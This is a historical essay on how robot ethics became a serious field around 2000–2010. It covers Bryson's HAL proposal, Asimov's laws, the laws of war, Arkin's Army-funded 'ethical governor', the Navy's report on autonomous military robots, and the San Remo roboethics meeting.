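# Military research on ethical robots and how robot ethics became a serious subject

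## Robot ethics around 2000

Robot ethics is the study of moral questions about how people build, use and treat robots. It covers robots ranging from toys that seem to have feelings to weapons that pick their own targets. Around 2000, few people worked in the field, and some others did not take them seriously. By about 2010, the US Army and Navy had paid researchers to study whether armed robots could follow the laws of war.

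Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has written about AI and society since 1996, wrote a paper on the ethics of human-like robots in 2000. Years later, she explained that she had written it with some humour because she did not know then that the US military might try to give robots ethical obligations. In the paper itself, she gave another reason for the light tone, saying that the subject was obviously fun.

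### A league of robot builders

Bryson (2000), in *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)*, called for a professional body for people who make human-like robots and software characters. The league shares its initials with the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bryson wrote the six-page, peer-reviewed paper for a symposium in Birmingham on artificial intelligence, ethics and "(quasi-)human rights".

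Bryson's model was the magicians' unions. Magicians deceive people for a living, and their unions teach members the ethical limits and warn the public how well professional trickery works. Bryson conceded that the unions cannot stop every faith healer, but said they do some good. She attached the code of the International Brotherhood of Magicians as an appendix, followed by the code of the role-playing game publisher TSR, which requires that heroes be able to defeat evil monsters.

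Members of the league would promise their customers honesty, serenity and selflessness. Honesty means that no seller may persuade a customer that a machine's needs matter as much as those of people or animals. Every product must also carry a disclaimer that its apparent joy or suffering is a programmed device. In products for small children, the characters themselves would deliver it. Because people will get attached to machines anyway, serenity requires that any agent that learns over time come with a way to save its state in case of a crash. Selflessness means that builders must never create artificial life that suffers, has political ambitions or has good reason to fear its own death. If a machine comes to hold knowledge of cultural value, its makers must be able to recreate it, so that nobody has to choose between saving the machine and saving a life.

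Bryson imagined a web page, low dues and T-shirts with slogans such as "Robots Won't Rule" and "You Have a Right to Autosave". One reviewer of her application thought it was a joke.

The worry behind it was real, though, and came from Bryson's experience in 1993 and 1994 on the first year of Cog, a humanoid robot project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Strangers who heard about her work, many of them PhD students at Harvard and MIT, kept telling her, unasked, that it would be wrong to unplug the robot. At that stage Cog was a collection of aluminium and motors that did nothing and was not plugged in. When told this, most still thought that nobody should unplug Cog once it worked.

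At first, the project's leaders usually answered that people should treat a robot as deserving moral attention once they began to empathise with it. They later said that they would stop unplugging Cog when their graduate students felt bad about doing so. Bryson thought that both answers relied on an unreliable instinct. People empathise with soap-opera characters and pet rocks, but fail to empathise with relatives who hold a different religion. Education does not reliably correct the instinct, since whole cultures have taught people to keep slaves with a clear conscience.

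She also distrusted consciousness as a test, because nobody really knows what the word means. If it means recalling one's own past states, she had already programmed a conscious machine, a Nomad research robot that remembered where it had been and reported aloud when its battery dropped by half a volt. She felt no duty to save it beyond its value as laboratory equipment. She thought suffering was a better test. Research on farm pigs had shown that bad housing leaves lasting marks on their behaviour, but engineers don't have to build that kind of vulnerability into a machine, and under her third promise they should not. She could not say how many people shared the confusion about Cog, because she had only stories, which she admitted were not data.

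The paper mentions war twice but does not discuss armed robots. Bryson used the soldier's duty to kill and to risk death as an example of a human duty that conflicts with self-interest. She also recalled the Manhattan Project physicists who built the atomic bomb and then petitioned their government not to drop it on cities. The lesson she drew was that it is too late for builders to act once someone else owns what they built.

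The theory behind the proposal came from *Just Another Artifact*, a 1998 conference paper that Bryson wrote with Phil Kime at the University of Edinburgh. They argued that ethics exists to hold societies together, and that it works because people feel obliged to those with whom they identify, first their families, then neighbours and others like themselves. In their view, people also take language and reasoning to be what makes them human, so they identify without good reason with a machine that manages a little of either. The result is either an exaggerated sense of duty (it would be murder to switch the machine off) or exaggerated fear (it will want power, as a clever person might). Bryson and Kime pointed out that a chess computer can beat almost anyone, though its program contains no representation of power or of human society.

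Bryson and Kime did take seriously the dangers that AI shares with factories, advertising and weapons, namely that the people in control will misuse it through carelessness or malice. They mentioned AI in charge of defence systems, and asked only that people take the same care with it as with any other critical equipment. Their example of good practice was a credit-card company whose software flags an odd purchase so that a human employee can phone the customer, and nobody is jailed on the basis of the program's output alone.

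People were thought to owe machines about as much as they owe libraries and works of art. Bryson (1998) argued more bluntly in *Q & A about Artificial Intelligence* that people have no obligation to a machine beyond what comes from the help it gives them or its worth as art.

### Duties to robots and duties of robots

Nearly everything so far concerns duties that people might have towards robots. The "ethical obligations" in Bryson's later remark are duties that the robots would have towards people, and these were the duties that interested the military.

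Philosophers have a pair of terms for this. A moral patient is something towards which others have duties. A moral agent is something that can have duties itself and take the blame for breaking them; the scholarly article *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* accordingly ties moral agency to accountability. The two can come apart. A dog is a moral patient, since it is wrong to torture one, but few people think that a dog which bites has broken a duty. In 2000 Bryson wanted builders to make sure that no robot ever became a moral patient. Whether one could be a moral agent hardly came up. It is the builders who make the league's three promises, and the robot promises nothing. (She took up that question later and answered that only people are responsible.)

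Robot ethics covers both directions, while machine ethics is only the attempt to make machines whose own choices follow moral rules. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in 1987, and the field includes the work on armed robots that the Army later funded under the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Usage varies, however. The philosopher James Moor, in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, used "robot ethics" to mean the study of robots that make ethical decisions, which is machine ethics as defined here.

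Machine ethics does not require moral agents. A lift that does not move when overloaded follows a safety rule, but nobody would blame the lift if the rule failed. Similarly, a weapon might hold its fire near a hospital because its software contains a rule against firing there, while the people who built and deployed it remain fully responsible. "Giving robots ethical obligations" can therefore mean either the engineering task of writing rules into a machine or the much stranger idea of holding the machine responsible for following them.

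In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), J. Storrs Hall, who wrote mainly about nanotechnology, observed that people had never thought of themselves as having moral duties to their machines, or of their machines as having any to them. He predicted that this was about to change. Like Bryson, he started from the premise that nobody knows what consciousness is, but he drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that until somebody does know, people had better treat whatever acts conscious as if it were. Bryson would presumably reply that engineers can avoid the dilemma by not building such a thing, but that works only as long as every engineer goes along with it.

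### Why the subject seemed light, and who took it seriously

In 2000, the best-known text on the ethics of robots was from science fiction: the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell formulated in 1940. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. The laws first appeared in print in the short story "Runaround", in which a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium from a place where gas would damage it. Speedy retreats to save itself, goes back to obey the order once the danger recedes, and ends up circling. As the robotics site Robohub retells it, the humans break the loop by risking their own lives, which brings the First Law into play.

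Readers sometimes thought engineers actually followed Asimov's laws. The science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer was asked about this often enough that he wrote an essay, *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991), explaining that the laws did not guide AI research. The laws also had little to apply to. Hall thought existing robots were often "stupider than insects", and industrial robots needed a carefully controlled environment because they had hardly any senses and no common sense.

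The scholarly literature was tiny. *AI Ethics*, an article on the history of the field, counts works in Google Scholar with both "AI" and "ethics" in the title: one in 1985, one in 1986, none from 1987 to 1990, three in 1998 and one in 1999. The count misses some of this small literature because it depends on the wording of titles, and it would leave out both Hall's essay and Bryson's proposal.

Some writers did take the subject seriously. The mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted in 1964 that artificial intelligence would conflict with deeply held religious and ethical values. LaChat, at a Methodist theological school in Ohio, took up that prediction in the 1980s in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*.

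In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, treated forty-five years of Asimov's fiction as a design exercise. He asked what would go wrong if engineers built the laws into real machines, and he found many problems. A robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins an experiment, because nobody specified how much force to use. One robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, another serves the milk, and a man dies although neither robot knowingly hurt him. Whoever writes the robot's definition of "human" decides whom the First Law protects. An intruder could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait. Clarke tried to repair the laws by adding more, including one that forbids a robot to act at all unless the laws govern its actions, but the longer list still did not make robots safe. He concluded that no set of rules can reliably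 constrain what robots do.

Clarke's conclusion goes further than Asimov's stories can support. A storyteller looks for rules that break, so the stories show how broad rules in ordinary language can fail, but not whether a narrow rule for a narrow task would work better. Clarke also wrote that there is no effective way to test whether a complex military system will follow its rules in a hostile environment, and this point doesn't depend on fiction. He mentioned a story, too, in which the US Department of Defense suppresses a project to build the perfect robot soldier, fearing that a machine with enough discretion to fight well would not tolerate foolish orders. (He credits the story to Asimov, but his reference list correctly names Algis Budrys as the author.) A later scholarly collection, *Machine Ethics*, reprinted Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* directly before a chapter on why the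 Three Laws are unacceptable as a basis for the field.

The work closest to what the military would later want came from Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had mostly studied animal cognition. Allen (2010) recalled in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that a leading figure in AI had listed problems philosophers could help with, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen had just been invited to write for an AI journal. He was not an ethicist, so he recruited a colleague who was, Gary Varner. They began with the technical question of whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's ethics requires in a given case. For Bentham, the right action is the one with the best balance of pleasure over pain, so a machine would have to trace an action's consequences for everybody affected. Allen later concluded that there is not enough time in the world to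 do this, even with perfect information.

According to *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, a 2000 paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a Moral Turing Test for judging whether an artificial moral agent had succeeded. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge puts written questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The moral version limits the questions to right and wrong. Passing would show that a machine can talk about morality as people do, but not that it will act well. Allen found that some people dismissed the idea of artificial moral agents as science fiction. Others assumed he was asking whether robots deserve rights, when he was asking about robots' duties to people.

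### The laws of war in brief

Asimov's First Law is no use to a soldier because it forbids injuring anyone. The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, permit much killing but limit it. They come from treaties, especially the Geneva Conventions and their later protocols, and from custom that binds all states.

The rule of distinction allows a force to attack only combatants and military objects. If an enemy mortar crew fires from a truck beside a block of flats, the crew and the mortar are lawful targets but the residents are not. A resident who carries shells to the truck may be attacked while he does so, and a crew member who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight may no longer be attacked. A robot would have to tell these people apart even if it could spot weapons perfectly.

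Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage it would bring. If a small missile would break two windows, the attack is probably legal. If the only bomb available would bring down the flats, it almost certainly isn't. Between those cases, there is no legal formula for weighing lives against advantage, so commanders have to judge. Military necessity adds that force must serve a legitimate military purpose, so nobody may bomb the truck for revenge after the crew has abandoned it and taken the mortar away. Necessity does not excuse breaking the other rules.

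Rules of engagement are a military force's orders on when and how its members may shoot. They can be stricter than the law but never looser. For example, a commander might forbid any strike within 200 metres of housing without approval from headquarters. A soldier who fired on a mortar crew within that distance could be disobeying orders without committing a war crime. A rule with a number in it is also much easier to program than one without.

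The more of the decision people leave to a machine, the more of this it would have to handle. With a remote-controlled weapon, a person looks at the truck through a camera, decides and fires, so the machine does not have to apply the law. A human-supervised weapon finds the crew and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. A fully autonomous weapon does the same with nobody watching, or with nobody able to step in. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition includes human-supervised weapons as well as fully autonomous ones, because a supervised weapon attacks unless the operator stops it.

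Both kinds of autonomous weapon existed before 2000, in narrow roles. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships, can detect an incoming missile and fire on it without a new command, while a crew supervises and can switch it off. Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radar and dives into any transmitter it finds. Sensors can recognise missiles and radar sets by speed or signal, so neither weapon has to distinguish combatants from civilians.

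## How defence agencies came to fund ethical robots

In 2000 the US Congress set the goal that a third of the armed forces' aircraft for strikes far behind enemy lines would be unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report funded by the US Navy, counted these goals among the main forces behind military robotics and worried that the deadlines would tempt developers to rush. But a vehicle that a soldier steers from a distance also counts as unmanned, and nobody has to program the laws of war into it, so the demand for ethical robots had to come from somewhere else.

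The Army's modernisation programme, Future Combat Systems, pushed in the same direction. It was meant to equip brigades with networked vehicles, drones and ground robots, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. One attraction was saving manpower, and Major General Charles Cartwright argued in an interview about the programme that unmanned systems would let fewer soldiers cover more ground. John Canning, a US Navy engineer, and Gerhard Dabringer cite him in a chapter of *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer, 2010), a collection that the Austrian defence ministry published.

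### Robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

When the Iraq war began in 2003, American bomb-disposal teams had almost no robots. By 2010, according to Canning and Dabringer, they had thousands. The reason was home-made roadside bombs, which caused over 40% of US casualties in Iraq between 2003 and 2008. The number of US military drones also grew, from 167 in 2001 to more than 7,000 in 2010.

Bryson put the number of US robots in Iraq at about 9,000 by 2008, a figure that is hard to confirm. Lin and colleagues had difficulty finding official statistics and relied on news reports, which gave over 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan combined by 2007. Both figures could be right if the fleet was growing fast enough, but they should be treated as rough estimates.

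Both figures count robots that did not decide for themselves whether to shoot. The PackBot, a tracked robot small enough to carry in a backpack, looked for bombs and set them off. The Talon SWORDS carried a machine gun, but a soldier at a safe distance fired it. Predator drones could fly themselves to a set of coordinates, but an operator in Nevada or Germany decided whether to release the missile. In 2008 Lin and colleagues knew of no American system in service that was fully autonomous across a wide range of situations.

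The pressure for more autonomy came partly from personnel costs, which are usually the largest cost over a weapon system's life. Remote-controlled robots save no personnel if each one needs its own operator. Canning and Dabringer describe a push towards one operator running many machines, but one person cannot aim the guns of ten robots at once. Speed also mattered, because some aircraft and missiles move too fast for a person to react. If a machine has to choose its own targets, someone has to ask what it may attack.

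By 2007 the Army was asking contractors to consider armed systems that could attack without human intervention. Briggs (2010), *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides, reproduces a passage from one of the Army's solicitations, taken from Arkin. The Army expected armed unmanned systems to become extremely common and to operate alone for long periods, with a human operator making the final decision to attack. It added: "Fully autonomous engagement without human intervention should also be considered, under user-defined conditions". The Army was inviting ideas and had not decided to field anything. The solicitation came a year after the Army had started paying Arkin, so it can't be the reason for his contract.

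Not everyone in the Pentagon was thinking this way. Also in 2007, the Defense Department published a 25-year plan for unmanned systems, and Lin and colleagues were surprised that it never used the word "ethics".

### The Army's contract with Ronald Arkin

Arkin had worked on autonomous robots for twenty years, largely with military uses in mind, when he attended an Army strategy meeting about future research. He brought up robot ethics when the group discussed the Army's heavy investment in robots. "To my surprise, I wasn't laughed out of the room," he told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, though he still found it hard to win people over to the subject.

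The Army Research Office, which funds university research, gave Arkin a three-year grant (number W911NF-06-1-0252) starting in July 2006. Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006) gave the amount as $290,000, which the magazine rounded to $300,000. Arkin said this was far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants, and suggested that the small sum might reflect how enthusiastic the department was about the work. His final report listed three half-time graduate students, an undergraduate working less than half time, and a tenth of his own time.

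The announcement promised robots that might act more humanely than people do under stress, and mentioned Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers had abused detainees. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described his two tasks as finding out what various groups thought about robots that kill and building an ethical code into a robot's control software.

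For the first task, Arkin and his student Lilia Moshkina ran an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and the general public. The survey closed in October 2007 and covered a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. Respondents found the soldier most acceptable in war and the autonomous robot least. Approval dropped most between the robot under a soldier's control and the autonomous one. Scouting was the most acceptable job for a robot and crowd control the least.

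| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An autonomous robot should not take human life, in open war or covert operations | 56% |
| Robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers | 66% |
| An autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical | 59% |
| Robots would make it easier to start wars | 69% |

These percentages come from a sample that was not representative of the public. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, well educated and fond of technology. Only 11% were women. One would expect such a sample to favour robots more than most people do, but over half objected to autonomous killing. Arkin analysed only the robotics researchers' answers quantitatively and compared the four groups qualitatively. The general public in the survey, which the Army funded, was less willing to accept robots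 in war than the soldiers and policymakers were.

The second task produced what Arkin called an artificial conscience. His team designed it on paper in 2007 and then built prototypes of its main parts. An ethical governor checked each proposed lethal action against encoded rules and blocked any that broke them. Another component gave the operator the reason whenever the robot refused to fire. Two people had to sign off to overrule a refusal, and a message would go to military lawyers for review. The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulation software, by putting a simulated drone through situations that involved lethal force. The Army therefore received a survey, a design and some demonstrations in simulation.

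In his interview in Dabringer's collection, Arkin said he favoured armed autonomous systems only in open, declared warfare where civilians had been warned of a possible attack. He thought them unsuitable where many civilians were present, as in many operations against insurgents. But the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which had put so many robots into service, were largely fought against insurgents.

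### The Navy's report on risk and ethics

The Office of Naval Research asked a broader question than the Army had, paying Lin, Bekey and Abney of California Polytechnic State University to survey the risks and ethics of autonomous military robots. For the survey, which they finished in December 2008, they consulted people who disagreed sharply, including Arkin, Canning and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of armed robots. But they didn't start from a neutral position. They wrote that they wanted to guide research responsibly without encumbering it, and they hoped to prevent a public backlash like the one that had held up genetically modified food.

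They began with a presumptive case for the robots. Robots can do the "dull, dirty, and dangerous" jobs, such as long reconnaissance missions or taking samples after a chemical attack. They do not tire or lose heart, and one machine may do the work of several soldiers. Following Arkin, they also expected robots to commit fewer war crimes because a robot feels neither fear nor anger. They cited an Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half said that they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot that records everything might deter such conduct merely by being there. (It might also ruin the trust within a squad, as they acknowledged.)

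Lin and colleagues pointed to failures that had already occurred. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's soldiers and wounding 14. In April 2008 reports circulated that armed SWORDS robots in Iraq had pointed their guns at friendly troops without an order. According to later reports, the robots had not done this and had malfunctioned only during development and testing. Lin and colleagues also rejected the idea that a robot does only what its programmers tell it to, because teams write millions of lines of code, no single member knows the whole program, and its parts can interact in untested ways.

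#### Three ways to program morality

The report's longest technical discussion is about how to put morality into a machine. It draws on *Moral Machines*, a 2008 book by Wendell Wallach of Yale and Colin Allen, who had begun working on artificial moral agents around 2000. If a robot works in a very limited setting, its designers can foresee every option it will face and fix the right response in advance. Allen and Wallach call this operational morality. In a more open setting, the robot will meet cases nobody foresaw and will need some ability to assess moral considerations for itself, which they call functional morality.

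A top-down design begins with an ethical theory and turns it into rules or calculations. Its weakness is that rules conflict and a machine must recognise when each one applies. A robot that must protect people from harm might see someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier. It would need enough information about medicine and war to recognise that the person is a surgeon. Programming the robot to bring about the best consequences would remove the conflicts between rules, but the robot might not finish the calculation in time, as Allen also concluded.

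In a bottom-up design, the robot learns what is acceptable by trial and feedback, as a child does. Engineers can also generate many versions of a program, keep those that behave best and combine them to make the next generation. Both methods work well when there is one clear goal, such as winning at chess, but morality has many goals, and anyone who selects programs for being "most moral" must already be able to say what that means. Engineers would also struggle to find out why a trained network chose one action over another. Lin and colleagues judged the learning methods of 2008 too crude for moral education.

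They preferred a hybrid of fixed rules and learning. They modelled it on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that judges character before acts. A good military robot would have the character of a good soldier, fierce towards enemies and reliable at telling them from everyone else. Since nobody could build this, they proposed giving the robot a partial character and sending it only into situations that character could handle.

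In the meantime, Lin and colleagues recommended a simpler approach: engineers should program the robot to obey the laws of war and its rules of engagement, "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality". These rules already exist in writing, and using them avoids having to settle which ethical theory is true. But this is a top-down method, and they had just explained why top-down rules fail in unforeseen cases. They argued that early robots would have narrow jobs, such as patrolling a border, where fewer surprises arise. That helps with rules about places and times, but much less with distinction, because even on a quiet border a machine must tell a smuggler from a soldier. They admitted that this problem would remain.

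#### What the report recommended

Lin and colleagues concluded that the sensible goal was a robot at least as ethical as a human soldier, rather than a perfect one, and that even this would be hard to achieve. They asked for rigorous testing, gradual introduction, more openness about military plans and clearer rules on who is legally responsible for accidents. They saw no need for a moratorium because they thought most of the dangers were not imminent and researchers could study them while development continued.

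Their most practical suggestions were ways around the difficulty of telling combatants from civilians. Commanders could confine lethal robots to a "kill box", a marked area where the robots may attack. Designers could give the robots less lethal weapons, at least at first. They could leave out any means of self-defence, so that a robot would not shoot merely because it might be damaged. Or they could let robots attack only machines and weapons, an idea Canning had been working on inside the Navy.

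### Canning's proposal: aim at the weapon

Canning developed his proposal by talking to lawyers. The US military must review the legality of every new weapon before it goes into full production. Navy lawyers told him that an armed robot designed to target people would need a human to identify the targets and control the weapon. If the robot targeted only weapons (the "bow" or the "arrow") and never the people using them (the "archer"), it might be allowed to fire by itself.

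Canning then found that the military had been doing this for years. Aegis air-defence systems on Navy ships have an automatic mode against incoming threats, and the Army's Patriot missile system has a similar one. CAPTOR sea mines attack enemy submarines but leave surface ships alone. He also pointed to landmines. Treaties have outlawed mines that kill people because they can't distinguish a soldier from a child, but mines that destroy tanks remain legal.

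Canning's favourite illustration was a robot that walks up to an enemy soldier, takes his rifle, saws it in half with a diamond-tipped blade, hands back the pieces and tells him to have a nice day. More realistically, he proposed disabling weapons without destroying them. A robot could jam a ship's steering or put a hole through a tank's gun barrel, and the crew might survive. He argued that even if some of the crew died, the attack could still be lawful, because they were combatants.

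Canning's rule has an advantage, since a radar or a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant in civilian clothes, but it does not remove the need for judgement. In the example of the mortar crew beside the flats, the rule would let a machine attack the mortar but not the men. A missile aimed at the mortar would kill the same people as one aimed at the crew, so somebody would still have to judge proportionality. The rule works best when the weapon is isolated, or when the robot can disable it with little force.

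Canning and Dabringer also used the lawyers' advice against Arkin's governor, arguing that a machine built to choose human targets was unlikely to pass legal review. They added that software as complex as an ethics module is always delivered with bugs, and that nobody would know when the last one had been fixed. The objection about bugs also applies to Canning's own machines, although a bug would presumably do less damage in a system that can only saw rifles in half.

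### Constraints, not blame or rights

These projects treated a robot's ethical rules as constraints on its actions. In Arkin's report, the artificial conscience "applies limits and constraints" on what the robot does. Briggs's slides show two kinds of constraint in the design, prohibitions that block an action and obligations that require one. Even what Arkin called guilt works this way. The software adds to a number when something bad happens, such as civilian deaths. If the number passes a set maximum, the robot may no longer use lethal force, an effect a commander could also get by taking away its ammunition.

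Arkin intended responsibility to stay with people. He wanted accountability engineered into the system from the start, and the sign-off procedure would record who had overruled the robot. His survey respondents blamed robots less than anyone else for lethal errors. Still, 40% held an autonomous robot responsible to a significant or very significant extent, though nothing Arkin had designed could bear that responsibility.

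Lin and colleagues used the more ambitious term "artificial moral agents". But by moral agency they meant the ability to make moral judgements and act on them, and their working definition of autonomy explicitly set moral responsibility aside, so a robot could be an agent in this sense without being blameworthy. They regarded the robots of their day as tools, morally no different from a hammer or a rifle. They considered whether the law might one day treat robots somewhat as it treats children, but could not say how a court would punish one. They left robot rights to the distant future. Canning's proposal needs no moral language about the robot, since it only restricts what the robot may aim at.

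Bryson said that the US military might try to give robots ethical obligations, and she was right in the engineering sense. The agencies paid for research into rules that restrict a weapon, but did not pay anyone to make the weapon answerable for breaking them.

### What the agencies did with the work

Arkin did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use his system. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told Communications of the ACM. He was somewhat encouraged that the department kept talking to him. His final report lists 26 talks, including ones at a workshop of the Office of the Secretary of Defense and at the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren in 2007, and to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots in 2009. The military was willing to listen, but these invitations did not commit it to using the software. The report's cover page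 carries the standard warning that its findings are not the Army's official position.

In 2007 Sharkey had suggested a less flattering explanation, that defence organisations might point to the ethicists they were funding as a reason to press ahead without dealing with the risks. Lin and colleagues took the worry seriously, though such an organisation could have pointed to them too. They replied that outsiders could judge the military's commitment by how much it spent on robot ethics and whether it followed the advice it received. They conceded that by the time anyone noticed, it might be too late for the victims. Judged by spending, Arkin's $290,000 over three years indicates that the military was interested in robot ethics but not strongly committed to it.

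In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years, about 25 times Arkin's grant, to a group of universities led by Tufts that included Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The researchers were to study moral competence in people and work out how to reproduce parts of it in robots. Their stock example was a robot medic rather than a weapon. The robot is carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken leg, and it has to decide whether to stop. Rules of engagement don't help with that decision, so the project went back to the broader morality for which Lin and colleagues had wanted a temporary substitute.

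In 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, started a programme named after Isaac Asimov, called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). DARPA chose seven teams, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, to develop benchmarks for measuring how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out.

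This addresses Clarke's earlier complaint that nobody could effectively test such systems. A benchmark could show that a drone holds its fire near a hospital in 990 of 1,000 simulated cases. It would be harder to score the drone on proportionality, because experienced commanders and lawyers may disagree about the right answer. Where they disagree, a high score would mean that the drone's choices match those of whoever wrote the test.

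## What made robot ethics serious

To explain the tone of her own paper, Bryson gave two reasons why robot ethics was no longer a joke. The military was interested in ethical robots, and the issues had become more serious as AI improved. She added that academics and other experts were getting serious too, but did not say that the military had prompted them.

There are three alternatives to the military explanation. Civilian roboticists, many of them Italian, may have built the field before any army funded it. Machine ethics may have developed independently in universities. Or the use of robots in homes and hospitals may have led people to ask the same questions regardless of the war in Iraq.

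The dates rule out the simplest version of the military explanation, that Army and Navy contracts started the field:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Allen, Varner and Zinser write about a Moral Turing Test |
| 2002 | The philosopher Robert Sparrow publishes a paper on robot pets |
| January 2004 | Roboticists and philosophers meet in San Remo, Italy |
| 2004 | An international engineering society sets up a committee on robot ethics, with Arkin as a member |
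| 2005 | American AI researchers hold a symposium on machine ethics |
| February–March 2006 | A European group meets in Genoa to map the ethical problems of robotics |
| July 2006 | The US Army's grant to Arkin begins |
| 2007 | Arkin publishes a technical report on his design, and Sparrow publishes "Killer Robots" |
| December 2008 | Lin, Bekey and Abney finish their report for the US Navy |

The contracts could still have changed a field that already existed. Defence agencies had also been paying for the robots themselves long before they paid anyone to think about ethics, and several of the people who took up robot ethics were reacting to those robots.

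### Armed robots and the people who studied them

In *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow recalled that he was writing about robot pets such as Aibo, Sony's robot dog, when he began reading about robotics and saw how much of the research the military funded. He then wrote "Killer Robots" to explore how moral responsibility relates to having a body, and because he feared that military robots would blur responsibility until nobody could answer for a particular death.

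He said the apparent success of the Predator and Global Hawk drones had since turned questions that looked like science fiction ten years earlier into urgent matters of policy. By about 2010 he had counted at least 23 ethical issues about robot weapons. He thought the most important was the ethics of killing people who cannot threaten you in return. That problem arises even with a remote-controlled Predator, and Arkin's artificial conscience would not solve it.

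George Bekey, the engineer who worked on the Navy's report, said in *Robots and Ethics* that the National Science Foundation had paid for most of his robotics research, but that he had also received several large defence contracts and grants in the 1990s. He was glad he could support his doctoral students, but he became increasingly uncomfortable with the work. He insisted that he was patriotic and was not directly criticising the US military. His long-standing concern about the uses of technology led him to join the engineering society's committee on robot ethics. Later he saw a news item about Patrick Lin, a philosopher who had just joined California Polytechnic, and got in touch. They wrote a proposal, which the Office of Naval Research chose to fund over many others.

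The Navy's report began with a proposal from researchers, and Arkin himself raised robot ethics at the Army's strategy meeting. The agencies were willing to fund work on the subject once someone brought it to them, but they did not start the debate.

Arkin gave more than one account of his change of mind. In a lecture that the Naval Postgraduate School reported in *Ethical Behavior in Lethal Autonomous Systems*, he dated it to the early 2000s, when he saw that his projects were succeeding. He wanted roboticists to discuss "what happens when we succeed, not if we succeed". He gave a fuller account in an interview with Ubois around late summer 2007, describing a "perfect storm" of events, only one of which was military.

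Robot ethics became a serious subject for Arkin when he saw a video after discussions with military colleagues. It showed an Apache helicopter attacking suspected insurgents who were planting roadside bombs. Arkin thought the crew had been right to kill the first two, but that what happened next came close to a breach of the Geneva Conventions, citing the rules on wounded people. He raised the incident with his sponsors. No robot was involved, though Arkin said one could have been.

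The other events were civilian. He accepted an invitation to the San Remo meeting. He created a course on robots and society, which later satisfied his college's ethics requirement. He had also spent ten years consulting for Sony on Aibo, work that troubled one of his daughters more than his Defense Department research did.

Other scholars described similar encounters with military technology. Sullins (2010) wrote in *Aspects of Telerobotic Systems* that he never intended to study military robots. He was a doctoral student working on autonomous robots and artificial life when the military uses of that research began to trouble him, shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Altmann (2010) wrote in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* that he had done physics research for disarmament for 25 years, and had examined military uses of very small machines for German arms-control projects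 in 2000 and 2001. Singer (2010) recalled in *The Future of War* that friends in the armed forces kept telling him about robots like those in the science fiction he had loved as a boy.

Most of these accounts come from Dabringer's collection of interviews on unmanned military systems, which typically open by asking how the person became interested in military robots. This sample is bound to favour the military explanation, since a book about robots in nursing homes would have included different people with different memories. The interviewees were also looking back after armed robots had become famous. Sparrow's and Arkin's accounts are still fairly convincing because they include toy dogs and an undergraduate course as well as weapons.

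### The San Remo meeting and what followed

Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics". Veruggio (2024) dates the definition to 2002, but he introduced the word publicly in January 2004, at the First International Symposium on Roboethics. His School of Robotics organised the symposium at Alfred Nobel's villa in San Remo, with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. For two days roboticists talked to philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists. Arkin remembered people from the Vatican and from Pugwash, the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons. IRI's *Outreach initiative*, from a robotics institute in Barcelona, calls it the first event to bring a group of roboticists together to discuss ethics.

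Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, argued that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers faced the ethics of their work only after alarming events, when a shocked public demanded bans or strict controls. He expected robotics to be next. His motive had little to do with the war in Iraq. The alarms he cited were about machines that copy themselves, including a warning from the nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat and a 2000 article in which Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, counted robotics among the technologies that might endanger the human species.

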